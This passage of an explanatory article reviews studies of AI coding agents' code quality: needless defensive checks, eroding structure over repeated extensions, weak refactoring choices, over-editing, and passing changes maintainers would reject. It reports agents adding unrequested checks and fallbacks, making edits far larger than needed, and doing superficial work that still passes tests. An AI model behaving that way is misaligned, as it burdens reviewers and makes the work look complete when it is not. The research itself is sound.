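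It may help more to give the agent the relevant facts. In ParanoiaEval, excess precautions fell by about two thirds when the decisive fact was a limit or decision stated in the instruction. They fell by only 21% when the decisive fact ruled out a failure, and facts of that kind were mostly in the repository. Luo and colleagues warn that the two groups differed in the kind of precaution as well as the location of the fact, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, an agent that hasn't read the relevant file is unlikely to know what it guarantees.

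### What a needless check costs

An agent can write a check for a missing delivery date in seconds, but a reviewer may need ten minutes to confirm that the date can never be missing, because they have to find every piece of code that saves an order.

Extra checks also multiply the paths through a function. Ten independent `if` statements allow up to 1,024 paths, even if only one of them ever runs. Tests can't reach the others without faking an impossible state, so nobody finds out whether the code on them works. If a function can return a made-up value, its callers may need checks of their own. The worst problem for the reviewer is that the one check that matters looks much like the other nine.

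The developers who rated ParanoiaEval's runs disliked needless precautions, even though every run they saw had completed its task. Where the project ruled out the failure in question, they would have accepted 45% of runs with needless precautions without changes, compared with 78% of runs without such precautions. The researchers showed them the fact that made each precaution unnecessary, an advantage ordinary reviewers don't have. Tests would rarely have exposed the problem, since 92.7% of all runs with excess precautions passed.

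Extra checks can be defended as an easy way to guard against failures. *AppForge* (2025), a benchmark in which models build Android apps, presents GPT-5's null checks and layers of fallbacks as robustness beyond the basic requirements. Some of those fallbacks may well be right, since an app's developers don't control the phones it runs on. A state that is impossible today may also become possible when the code changes.

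That is a good argument for a check that fails loudly:

```python
assert order.delivery_date is not None
```

An assertion that an order has a date stops the program if the date is missing. It takes little effort to read because it records what the author assumed, and if a later change breaks that assumption, the error shows where. A silent default protects less well because it hides the unlikely failure when it finally happens.

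Some fallbacks are still worth having. If the order page can't load the delivery date, it can show "date unavailable" with the rest of the order, and no customer will mistake that for a date. A fallback delivery fee of 0 is riskier because it looks like a real fee in the shop's accounts.

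## How complexity builds up when agents extend code

A single needless check does little harm. Programmers worry more about what happens when an agent repeatedly extends its own code. Most coding benchmarks can't measure this because they end after one task, so nobody has to change the code afterward.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents build on their own code over several rounds and measured its structure after each one.

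### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

The researchers wrote 36 problems by hand. The problems have three to eight stages each, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it extends the program to meet a new specification. Every checkpoint starts a fresh session, so the agent can read its old code but has no record of why it wrote the code that way.

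One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a text pattern.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search for code by its structure, such as a certain kind of function call with any arguments.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code, and fix matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program in step 1 has to rework that logic in step 2 and again in step 5. If the agent puts each language behind a common interface, it can add the later languages without changing the rest of the program. The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent must decide for itself how to structure the code.

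Agents never see the tests or their scores. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. A bug from checkpoint 2 can therefore make checkpoints 3, 4 and 5 fail too, so Orlanski and colleagues also report an isolated score that excludes the earlier tests.

The 15 models tested ran in the command-line tools programmers normally use. In the main runs, the agent's prompt was an instruction to write a program that solves the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do."

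### Erosion and verbosity

A function without branches has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. The researchers combined this count with the function's length:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating. Structural erosion is the share of a program's mass that sits in its complex functions:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

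The cutoff of 10 follows Radon, a popular tool for analysing code. Suppose the online shop's program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `place_order` | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| `find_address` | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| `format_date` | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Only `place_order` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200/234, or 0.85. The measure is meant to catch agents' habit of adding a feature by putting another branch in a function that already has many, when they could have written a new function or reorganised the old one.

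Suppose someone cuts `place_order` into four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 6. Each function has a mass of 30, none is above the cutoff, and erosion falls from 0.85 to 0. But the program has hardly changed, since the original function had 19 branches and the four new ones have 20 in total.

Splitting the function helps the reader if each piece does a recognisable job, such as checking the stock or taking the payment, but if the pieces are called `place_order_part_1` to `place_order_part_4` and pass along the same dozen variables, the reader has to open four functions to follow one process. Erosion is 0 in both cases, so anyone who optimises for the score can get it to 0 without improving the design.

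Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

In a program of 100 lines, 12 lines might match a pattern and 20 might be duplicates, with 2 lines in both groups. Verbosity is then 30/100, or 0.30.

### What happened over the checkpoints

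No agent passed every test for any of the 36 problems. The best agent, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints on the strict score and 28.1% on the isolated score.

Structure usually got worse as agents extended the code. Erosion rose in 77% of runs (a run is one agent's attempt at one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 functions of complexity 10 or more and ended with 23.7. A bigger program will have more such functions even if it is well designed, but erosion is a share, so growth alone doesn't raise it. Almost all of the rise in verbosity came from duplicated code, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

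One of Claude Opus 4.7's programs shows how this happens. Its `main()` function, where the program starts, had 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint. It used argparse, the standard Python library for reading the options that a user types after a command. Seven checkpoints later it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had thrown argparse out and was reading the options by hand, with two branches for each because users can type `--role admin` or `--role=admin`. Simplified, one pair looks like this:

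```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

The program has seven such pairs, which differ only in the option's name, and the agent never wrote a helper function for them. No single pair looks terrible in a diff, so a reviewer who saw only the change that added the fifth might well have approved it.

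The hand-written option reader also does a job that a library already did, which seems to be a common fault. *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler, 2026) reports from newer benchmark results that agents now write better code but rebuild existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions. Neither of the two scores measures this fault directly. A rewritten library function doesn't duplicate anything inside the program, and it doesn't raise erosion if the agent splits it into small pieces.

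Correctness also fell as the programs grew. The pass rate for core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification mentions or shows, fell the most, from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The pass rate for tests of error behaviour fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, and for hidden tests of ordinary functions it fell from 62.7% to 57.7%. Agents have a reputation for guarding against every possible error, yet they got worse at handling the errors that the tests covered. But later specifications are more demanding, so these figures don't show that the worsening structure caused the failures.

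Newer models solve slightly more, but at least one of them has much higher erosion. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, has a leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page that gives GPT-5.6 Sol a strict score of 14.29% and an erosion of 0.658. GPT-6 Astra, from September, strictly solves 16.33%, or 32 of the 196 checkpoints. An earlier version of the page gave GPT-5.5 the same strict score as GPT-5.6 Sol but an erosion of only 0.494. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a higher effort setting, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't support the idea that structure improves automatically as models get stronger. Dex Horthy, whose company HumanLayer is built on the claim that unattended agents ruin code bases, argued in September that they still do. He cites SlopCodeBench and a failed experiment at his own company, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*.

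### Whether human repositories are a fair standard

Orlanski and colleagues also ran the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human repositories and 0.68 across the agents' checkpoints. Average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44 respectively, and only 18 of the 473 repositories exceeded the agents' average.

These gaps are large, but the two groups differ in much more than who wrote the code. The agents' programs are new and are mostly command-line tools and small services. Much of the work in such programs is reading input and deciding what to do with it, which naturally produces a few functions with many branches. The repositories include web frameworks and scientific libraries developed over years. They are also maintained projects, so the sample probably leaves out human code that became unmanageable and was abandoned.

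The human scores aren't low just because the sample contains famous projects. The researchers compared repositories by GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and found an average erosion of 0.33 in those with fewer than 100 stars and 0.37 in those with more than 10,000. But stars don't measure a project's size or age, so this comparison doesn't rule those out as explanations.

The verbosity comparison may cover agents' wasteful habits better than people's, because the researchers based many of their 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write and on complaints from social media. A high score also isn't always a sign of bad design. Hugging Face's transformers library, one of the human outliers, scores 0.45 because it keeps a separate file for each family of models and repeats much of the code between them.

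The speed of decline is even harder to compare, because a step is a different amount of work for agents and for people. Erosion rose by 0.0264 per step for agents, about five times the 0.0053 for people. An agent's step is an entire new specification, which can mean rewriting a third of the program or more. In the human repositories, a step is the interval between two commits (saved changes) that the researchers sampled at random from the project's history, which could cover a day's work or a year's.

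A fairer test would give human programmers the same 36 problems, one specification at a time, with the same advice that they only need to pass. Some of them would surely write a very long `main()`. Without that test, the paper's best evidence is its comparison of agents with themselves, which doesn't depend on the human sample. In about three quarters of runs, the code ended up more eroded than it began.

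### Asking for better code

If agents write badly structured code only because nobody asks for anything better, instructions should fix it. The researchers tried this with a prompt they called anti-slop. It warns against "god functions", abnormal defensive checks, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, trivial wrappers and "a ton of helper methods". Three OpenAI models ran with both prompts:

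| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strictly solved | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% |

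With a paragraph of advice, GPT-5.5's erosion fell to 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity came close to the human level. This is strong evidence that high erosion is largely default behavior, because a model that was unable to write shorter functions would not start doing so when asked.

The advice may have made GPT-5.5's code less correct. Its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. The table has one run for each prompt, and one early bug can fail several checkpoints in a row, so a few unlucky mistakes could account for much of the gap. Its isolated score fell less, from 55 checkpoints to 47, and GPT-5.4 gained four on that score. But GPT-5.5 also did worse on the core tests, so the loss may well be real. One possible reason is that a model told to avoid unusual checks also leaves out necessary ones, although the researchers don't report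 error-test results separately for each prompt.

The advice also didn't stop the decline. Programs started out cleaner but, in most cases, eroded at about the same rate as without the advice. Only GPT-5.4's programs ended with better structure than they started with.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested more persistent instructions on four newer models, using 35 of the 36 problems. Agents received a message after every turn in which they changed code. In the control condition, the message contained only general advice on readable code. In another condition, it also listed each function with a complexity above 6 that the agent had just changed, and asked the agent to reduce that complexity.

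General advice worked much better for some models than for others. At the last checkpoint, average erosion was 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 but 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. When the messages named the large functions, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. So the steady decline that Orlanski and colleagues saw isn't inevitable. Luna could break up its large functions, but mostly didn't until a program identified them.

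Chapados and colleagues tested whether the code became simpler or whether the agents just cut it up, as in the `place_order` example. In the programs from both conditions, they took each helper function with only one caller, put its code back into that caller, and measured erosion again. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the difference between the conditions remained, so most of the improvement in the score came from splitting functions.

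The agents did more than split up code, because total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. The agents do not seem to have produced many functions with names like `part_1`. But they were following a limit that someone else had chosen, which is much easier than deciding what to simplify.

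The effect on correctness was small, if there was one. With messages about both complexity and test coverage, the four models together passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests than with general advice (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second statistical analysis found a small loss, so Chapados and colleagues don't rule one out. Even so, their results make it less likely that improving structure has to reduce correctness as much as it seemed to with GPT-5.5.

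The effect of instructions may also depend on the program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared four sets of instructions on two software architectures, using eleven measures of structure. The wording changed the structure more when the agent was editing one architecture than the other. A prompt that works well on one code base may therefore not work as well on another.

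It isn't clear where the default comes from. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) names two features of training that might make models wordy. When models learn from people's ratings, much of the improvement in their scores can come from longer answers. A common algorithm for training on automatically graded tasks is also biased toward longer output, especially when the output is wrong. Both findings come from research on text in general, not from studies of code quality.

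### Whether erosion makes the next change harder

Erosion matters only if it makes later work harder. SlopCodeBench allows a direct test of this because every checkpoint except the last is followed by another. Orlanski and colleagues correlated several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the pass rate and cost of the next. A correlation of 0 means a measure has no value as a simple predictor, and 1 or −1 means it predicts perfectly.

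| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will succeed at the next checkpoint. The researchers varied the cutoff and the weight given to length, and even the best variant reached only −0.136. Line count was a better predictor of both outcomes. That is probably partly because longer programs come later, when the specifications are harder, but eroded programs also come later.

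This is a serious problem for treating erosion as a measure of taste, because a good measure would predict how later changes go. Erosion may still matter to people, who have to hold a function in their heads in a way that agents don't. The damage may also take more than eight checkpoints to appear. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help as programs grow, but concede that current benchmarks can't show this.

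The CodeThread experiment by Patel and colleagues points to a different cause. In it, agents did follow-on tasks on agent-written and human-written versions of the same functions. The experiment turned 1,377 benchmark tasks, from 78 repositories in ten programming languages, into chains of two pull requests, one for the functions and one for the follow-on task.

Starting from agent-written code hurt some kinds of follow-on task more than others. Averaged over the four models, the success rate fell by 4.1 percentage points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. That order makes sense if the code's design is the problem, since a bug fix may change a single line while refactoring requires an agent to understand how the parts of the code fit together.

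But complexity measures mostly did not explain the gap. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded from only one of the two versions, and in 64.3% of these it was the human version. Patel and colleagues found that the odds of the human version being the successful one were 1.83 times as high if the agent's version had changed how the program checked its input or handled errors.

These changes are often small. Where the original function raised an error for a missing value, the agent's version might return nothing, like the delivery fee that falls back to 0. Another version might add a check that rejects input the original accepted. The tests for the first pull request pass either way. An LLM judge (a language model used to grade the code) traced the later failure to such a difference in about a fifth of the cases it examined. Most of the other failures remain unexplained.

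CodeThread doesn't show that large functions are harmless, though. The agents filled in only 3.5 functions at a time on average, and human programmers had already chosen each function's name, parameters and file, so the agents had very little chance to make a structural mistake. In SlopCodeBench they could easily make one, but nobody substituted a human design to see whether the next checkpoint would have gone better. Neither experiment therefore tests the fear programmers voice most often, that an agent's early choice of architecture will make all later work harder.

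### Whole projects and real pull requests

People supervise most of the agents that work on real software, so the quality of the results could differ from that of unattended benchmark runs. For *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) built ten applications with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and a person guided the agent through each feature. The projects averaged 16,965 lines and had an average correctness score of 91% in the researchers' manual tests.

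Two tools that search code for design problems, CodeScene and SonarQube, still reported 1,305 and 3,193 issues respectively. Duplicated code, complex functions and overly long functions were among the most common, as in SlopCodeBench. Poor exception handling was also common.

The totals are hard to interpret because there is no human version of the ten applications, so nobody knows whether a team would have produced fewer than 3,193 issues in about 170,000 lines. Kashif and colleagues also discarded 1,612 of SonarQube's reports as false alarms, about a third of the original number. The two tools agreed on only 133 issues, so even programs written to find weak design mostly find different problems. The study does show that a person can steer an agent to a large working application and still end up with a lot of repeated code.

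Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, has the human comparison that Kashif and colleagues lack. The study covers 37,623 pull requests to public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Five commercial agents wrote most of them, and people working on some of the same projects wrote 4,027. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days and looked for reverts, in which someone undoes an earlier change:

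| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Of the five agents, only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance would easily explain, and they differ in opposite directions. Pooling all five would have made AI look modestly better than people, almost entirely because of Codex.

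Claude Code's additions also had a typical maximum nesting depth of four levels, compared with three for everyone else, and the most branches per line. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the heavier structure may partly reflect larger tasks. The size difference also affects the comparison of follow-up commits. Claude Code needed far fewer per changed line than people did, but its count was divided by nearly ten times as many lines.

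This doesn't contradict SlopCodeBench, because the two studies measure code at different stages. In the benchmark, the agent builds each step on everything it has already written. Kraishan's revert figures cover only changes that a maintainer had accepted, and maintainers had presumably rejected the worst designs. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's, so some agents' changes went through a much stricter filter than others'. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, and may keep the awkward ones for themselves.

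Reverts are a crude sign of design quality. A team usually reverts a change because it broke something, and will probably keep one that only made the code harder to follow. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most, so some of them may have undone someone else's work. A 90-day window also misses design problems that appear only after a year.

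Some evidence suggests that AI coding tools can harm a codebase gradually. Kashif and colleagues describe earlier research by He and colleagues that compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. Development sped up only temporarily after adoption, but the code became more complex and stayed that way.

The agents in Kraishan's study are all more than a year old, so their ranking is probably out of date. But newer agents also differ from one another. With the plain prompt in SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 had an average erosion of 0.49 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.76. The human repositories scored 0.34, so GPT-5.5 was closer to them than to Opus.

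## Whether agents can choose what to simplify

The agents in Chapados and colleagues' experiment broke up long functions that a program had listed for them. On a real project, somebody first has to decide what is wrong with the code, and an agent that carries out refactorings well might still be bad at choosing them.

Suppose the shop that stored its delivery dates as text now has conversion code in a dozen files. A programmer could tell an agent to store real dates and delete that code. The agent then has to find every affected line and keep the tests passing. If the programmer instead says "clean up date handling", the agent also has to notice that the conversion code exists only because the dates are text. If it misses this, it might tidy the conversion code instead of deleting it.

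### A hundred refactorings by human developers

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately. It used 100 large refactorings by human developers from 87 GitHub repositories, which edited an average of 92 files and 2,605 lines. Agents received the code from before each change and one of two prompts. The detailed prompt described the refactoring in about 1,900 characters. The open prompt, which averaged 38 characters, named only an area to improve, such as "Refactor routing system".

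To score the results, the researchers used static rules, which are patterns that a program can look for in code without running it. One task comes from a web application whose developers replaced a general function for reading shared data with a separate function for each kind of data:

```js
// before
const { theme } = useStoreSelector(state => state.settings)
// after
const theme = useSettingStore(state => state.theme)
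```

One rule checks that calls to `useStoreSelector` are gone. Another checks for a call to any function whose name starts with `use` and ends with `Store`, so an agent that chose the name `useSystemStore` would also satisfy it. The average task has 63 rules for patterns that should disappear and 18 for patterns that should appear. An agent wrote the rules without seeing the developers' new code, and a program then discarded any rule that didn't distinguish the old version from the new one.

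The score combines the rules with the project's tests:

alignment = tests pass (0 or 1) × share of rules met

In the Go library gqlgen, for example, the developers replaced the type name `interface{}` with its newer, shorter equivalent, `any`. That task has 17 rules for the new pattern and 73 for the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all 17 and 67 of the 73, so its share was 84/90, or 0.93. Its alignment is also 0.93 if the tests pass, but 0 if they fail. An agent that changes nothing also gets 0, because the original code fails every rule.

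### Told what to do, or told where to look

GPT-5.2 did best of the five models with both prompts:

| What GPT-5.2 had to work from | Tests pass | Rules met | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed description | 76.0% | 89.0% | 69.6% |
| Focus area only | 87.0% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Focus area, with a plan first | 87.0% | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Focus area, with a judge choosing among its plans | 81.0% | 25.5% | 20.6% |

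In the third row, the agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a fresh session. In the fourth, it wrote five plans, and an LLM judge that had read the detailed description picked the closest one. That judge couldn't be used in practice because the description gives the answer, but a maintainer who already has a refactoring in mind could make the same choice. GPT-5.2's score suggests that its plans sometimes include something close to what the developers did. Choosing among plans didn't help every model. Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.7% with a single plan and 10.1% with the judge.

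GPT-5.2's lead almost disappeared when the agents had to find the refactoring themselves. Given detailed descriptions, it scored about twice as high as the next model, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini (34.4%). Given only a focus area, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% and Codex Mini 7.2%. This fits the idea that finding a refactoring and carrying it out are different abilities, although models have little room to differ when scores are this close to zero.

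### What the agents did instead

The researchers also examined some of the agents' changes by hand. For Mockito, a Java testing library, the open prompt was "Improve internal organization and naming". Mockito's developers had divided one large package of internal code into five and renamed several core classes. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly corrected spelling mistakes in class names. When the judge chose among its plans, GPT-5.2 created all five packages, with correct imports in more than 60 files.

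For Amazon's AWS command-line tool, the prompt was "Update test mocking dependencies". Its tests used an outside library called `mock`, which replaces parts of a program with stand-ins during testing. The developers had switched to Python's built-in version and changed the imports in 178 test files. GPT-5.2 changed two shared files and added a compatibility shim, which is code that redirects an old interface to a new one. All 178 test files kept their old imports, and GPT-5.2 met 3.1% of the rules.

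A reviewer can read the shim in a minute, but every test file still appears to use the outside library, and a programmer has to find the shim to learn otherwise. In Ousterhout's terms, this makes the code more obscure. GPT-5.2 met 60.9% of the rules on the same task when it planned first, so it could make the fuller change.

### Whether a low score means no taste

*CodeTaste* concludes in its lay summary that future agents need "better taste, not just better code-writing ability". A score of 7.9% might instead mean that 38 characters are too few to show what the developers did.

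The prompt for Bytebase, a tool for managing databases, was "Refactor routing system". Routing is the code that decides which part of a program handles a given address, and Bytebase has routing code in both its server and its web interface. The developers had tidied the route names in the interface, but Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the server's routing and scored 0%. Maybe the server's routing needed work too. The agents couldn't ask anyone which part the prompt meant, as a colleague would have done.

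The rules also favor the developers' original choice when others may be as good. On the AWS task, Sonnet 4.5 switched 144 of the 178 test files to Python's built-in version, which was the point of the refactoring. It met only 15.6% of the rules, largely because it imported the library directly, whereas the developers had imported it through a shared project file. Thillen and colleagues call this "a bit harsh".

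They tried to filter out rules that enforce arbitrary choices, but the filter was imperfect. A human expert checked 30 of the rules for new patterns and thought 5 of the 19 that the filter had kept were too restrictive. Overly restrictive rules for new patterns can't explain most of the shortfall, because rules for new patterns make up only about a fifth of the total. GPT-5.2 also met just 10.3% of the rules for removing old patterns, which leave an agent much freer to choose the replacement.

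Agents also lacked some of the information that developers use. *Why Developers Refactor Source Code* (2021) found that how often code had changed and been faulty significantly influenced whether developers refactored it, as did the experience of the people working on it. Thillen and colleagues had to delete each project's history so that agents couldn't look up the answer. This left the agents with only the latest version of the code, without the developers' knowledge of which files had caused trouble.

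A model can miss the refactorings that developers chose and still identify others. In an older experiment, *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024), a GPT model found 28 of 180 refactorings that developers had made, and a Gemini model found 7. But when the researchers read 54 of the models' answers closely, they counted 112 refactoring opportunities that the models had identified. People also disagree about such choices. *Less is More* (2016) found that developers, textbooks and tools can differ on which code smells matter.

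Nobody gave the same open prompts to a second group of human developers, so there is no way to know what a good score would be. If developers who knew each project, but not the change, averaged 10%, the test would mostly measure guesswork, and GPT-5.2 would be about as good at guessing as they are. If they averaged 50%, the agents would clearly be missing something. Developers new to the project would make a useful third group, because the gap between their scores and the insiders' would show how much the result depends on local knowledge rather than taste. These scores would not show whether the agents' own choices were good. To judge that, reviewers would have to compare the rival versions without knowing who wrote them.

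Even without a human baseline, I think the results support the narrower claim that agents attempt too little when the request is vague. Correcting class names is a poor answer to a request for better organisation, whatever Mockito's developers did. Excluding comments, configuration and similar lines, GPT-5.2 edited 632 lines per task when given only the focus area, while the developers edited 1,954. When it planned first, it edited 1,672 lines and its alignment nearly doubled. So some of this limited editing is default behaviour, like the long functions in SlopCodeBench.

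### Newer models and known faults

The five models are old by now. LogicStar, a company that two of the researchers work with, runs a *CodeTaste* page whose leaderboard had no newer models as of November 2026. Later results are mostly about carrying out a refactoring that someone else has chosen.

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* has 70 such tasks. In one, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain into its own function. To resolve a task, the agent must pass the tests and meet every essential item on a rubric, a written list of criteria that an LLM judge applies. Anthropic's Fable 5 resolved 54.8% of the tasks, give or take about seven points. On a sample of 30 tasks, Anthropic's Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months. Agents often added duplication when they were supposed to remove it, because they copied code to its new place without deleting the original.

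Agents also stop too early when a change affects many files. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents precise specifications for 170 refactorings. The best, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2%. The researchers examined the work of two models, which usually found the central files but failed to update everything that depended on them. GPT-5.2 completed only 21.8% with a simpler harness, so the tools around the model mattered a great deal.

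Researchers can avoid relying on a single historical answer by planting the fault themselves. *SmellBench* (2026) does this by adding code smells to clean code from real projects. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 50.34 for eliminating them. Agents mainly handled smells confined to one place and struggled with those that spread across files. Most models still passed more than 80% of the tests.

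Pointing out the faults helps, at least in small programs. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 single-file programs twice, once on its own judgement and once with CodeScene's reports of code smells. With the reports, the agent moved from cosmetic edits towards structural ones. The share of refactorings that passed the tests and improved CodeScene's score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. However, the researchers judged the agent by the same score it was working towards, and Borg works for CodeScene. On the most degraded files, the reports made the results worse because bigger changes broke more programs. The agent used a small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

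In ordinary projects, where a person usually directs the agent, the refactorings look more like human ones. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,907 commits in which agents set out to refactor Java projects. Low-level edits such as renaming a variable made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's. More than half of the agents' refactorings were high-level. They made classes slightly smaller and simpler but didn't consistently reduce the number of known design smells.

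### Edits larger than the task

Agents given a vague request for a large refactoring tend to change too little. On small bug fixes, many of them change too much, which researchers call over-editing. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two tiny faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One function needed only a one-line repair, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and extra data processing. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests.

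The researchers measured edits in tokens, the names, symbols and keywords that make up code. They counted how many tokens an edit inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the length of the longer version, and subtracted the same figure for the smallest repair:

excess = size of the model's edit − size of the smallest repair

In a 100-token function, if the smallest repair replaces one token and the model replaces 31, the excess is 0.31 − 0.01, or 0.30. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.299 at high reasoning effort, more than four times Claude Opus 4.7's average. So over-editing isn't simply a result of capability. The measure also matches what reviewers want. Three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, and in 94.8% of the pairs with a majority verdict, the majority found the repair with less excess easier to review.

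Zhu and colleagues then looked at 530 working repairs that changed far more code than necessary. In 64.2% of them, the model had added broad checks or fallbacks, the habit that Ronacher and Karpathy complain about. In 34.7%, it had changed what the function returns or what else it affects, which could break other code even though the tests pass.

Adding a prompt instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. For GPT-5.5, the excess fell by almost half. The share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. As with planning in CodeTaste, the size of the edit depended heavily on how the request was framed, so it is a poor sign of how much change the code needed.

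*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop refactoring when they should. A simulated user asked agents to refactor 60 small, clean Java programs ten times in a row, without ever saying what to improve. Measures of complexity and code smells improved mostly in the first round, but agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. On the shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three rounds on average. When the user kept asking, it started again and changed nearly seven times as many lines as the original program contained.

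Few real users are this stubborn, and Jiang and colleagues made the test demanding on purpose. The kinds of edits the agents made are more informative. In the larger programs, all student projects, GPT-5.5 moved code out into a new function or class 22.6 times per project and merged one back into its caller 0.1 times. Clean code may contain little worth merging at the start, but the agents kept creating new pieces and hardly ever merged them back. Asked only to improve the code, they made it longer and divided it further.

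## Whether maintainers would accept the code

Most of the scores so far come from programs that count things such as long functions, duplicated lines or needless edits. Mergeability is whether a maintainer would accept a change, which depends on how well the code fits the project's conventions, documentation and design as well as on whether it passes tests. It covers more than taste, since a maintainer will also send back a well-designed change that comes without tests. But maintainers have to maintain the code they accept, so they have good reason to care how easy it will be to change.

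### Changes that had already passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of agents' work on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source projects, and an agent solves an issue if its change passes a set of tests. METR wanted to know how many of the passing changes a maintainer would merge.

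Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 issues. Two of the maintainers work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether good work was failing the tests, and found that this had happened on only one of 27 issues. It also mixed in 47 pull requests by human developers that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any of the code came from.

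The maintainers either accepted each pull request or requested changes. They also gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Two of METR's choices favoured the agents. It told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and it deleted debugging files that agents had left behind.

### Adjusting for the human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human pull requests, or 68%, although each had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks:

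adjusted merge rate = share of changes accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, and found that test scores exceeded merge rates by an average of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and would have had about 23% of its changes merged, or 34% after the adjustment.

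The division is exactly right if maintainers accept 68% of the changes that deserve merging and none of the others. If they sometimes let a bad change through, the adjusted rate is too high. The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 pull requests, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Sampling error alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would still leave a gap of between 15 and 30 points.

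### Why the maintainers asked for changes

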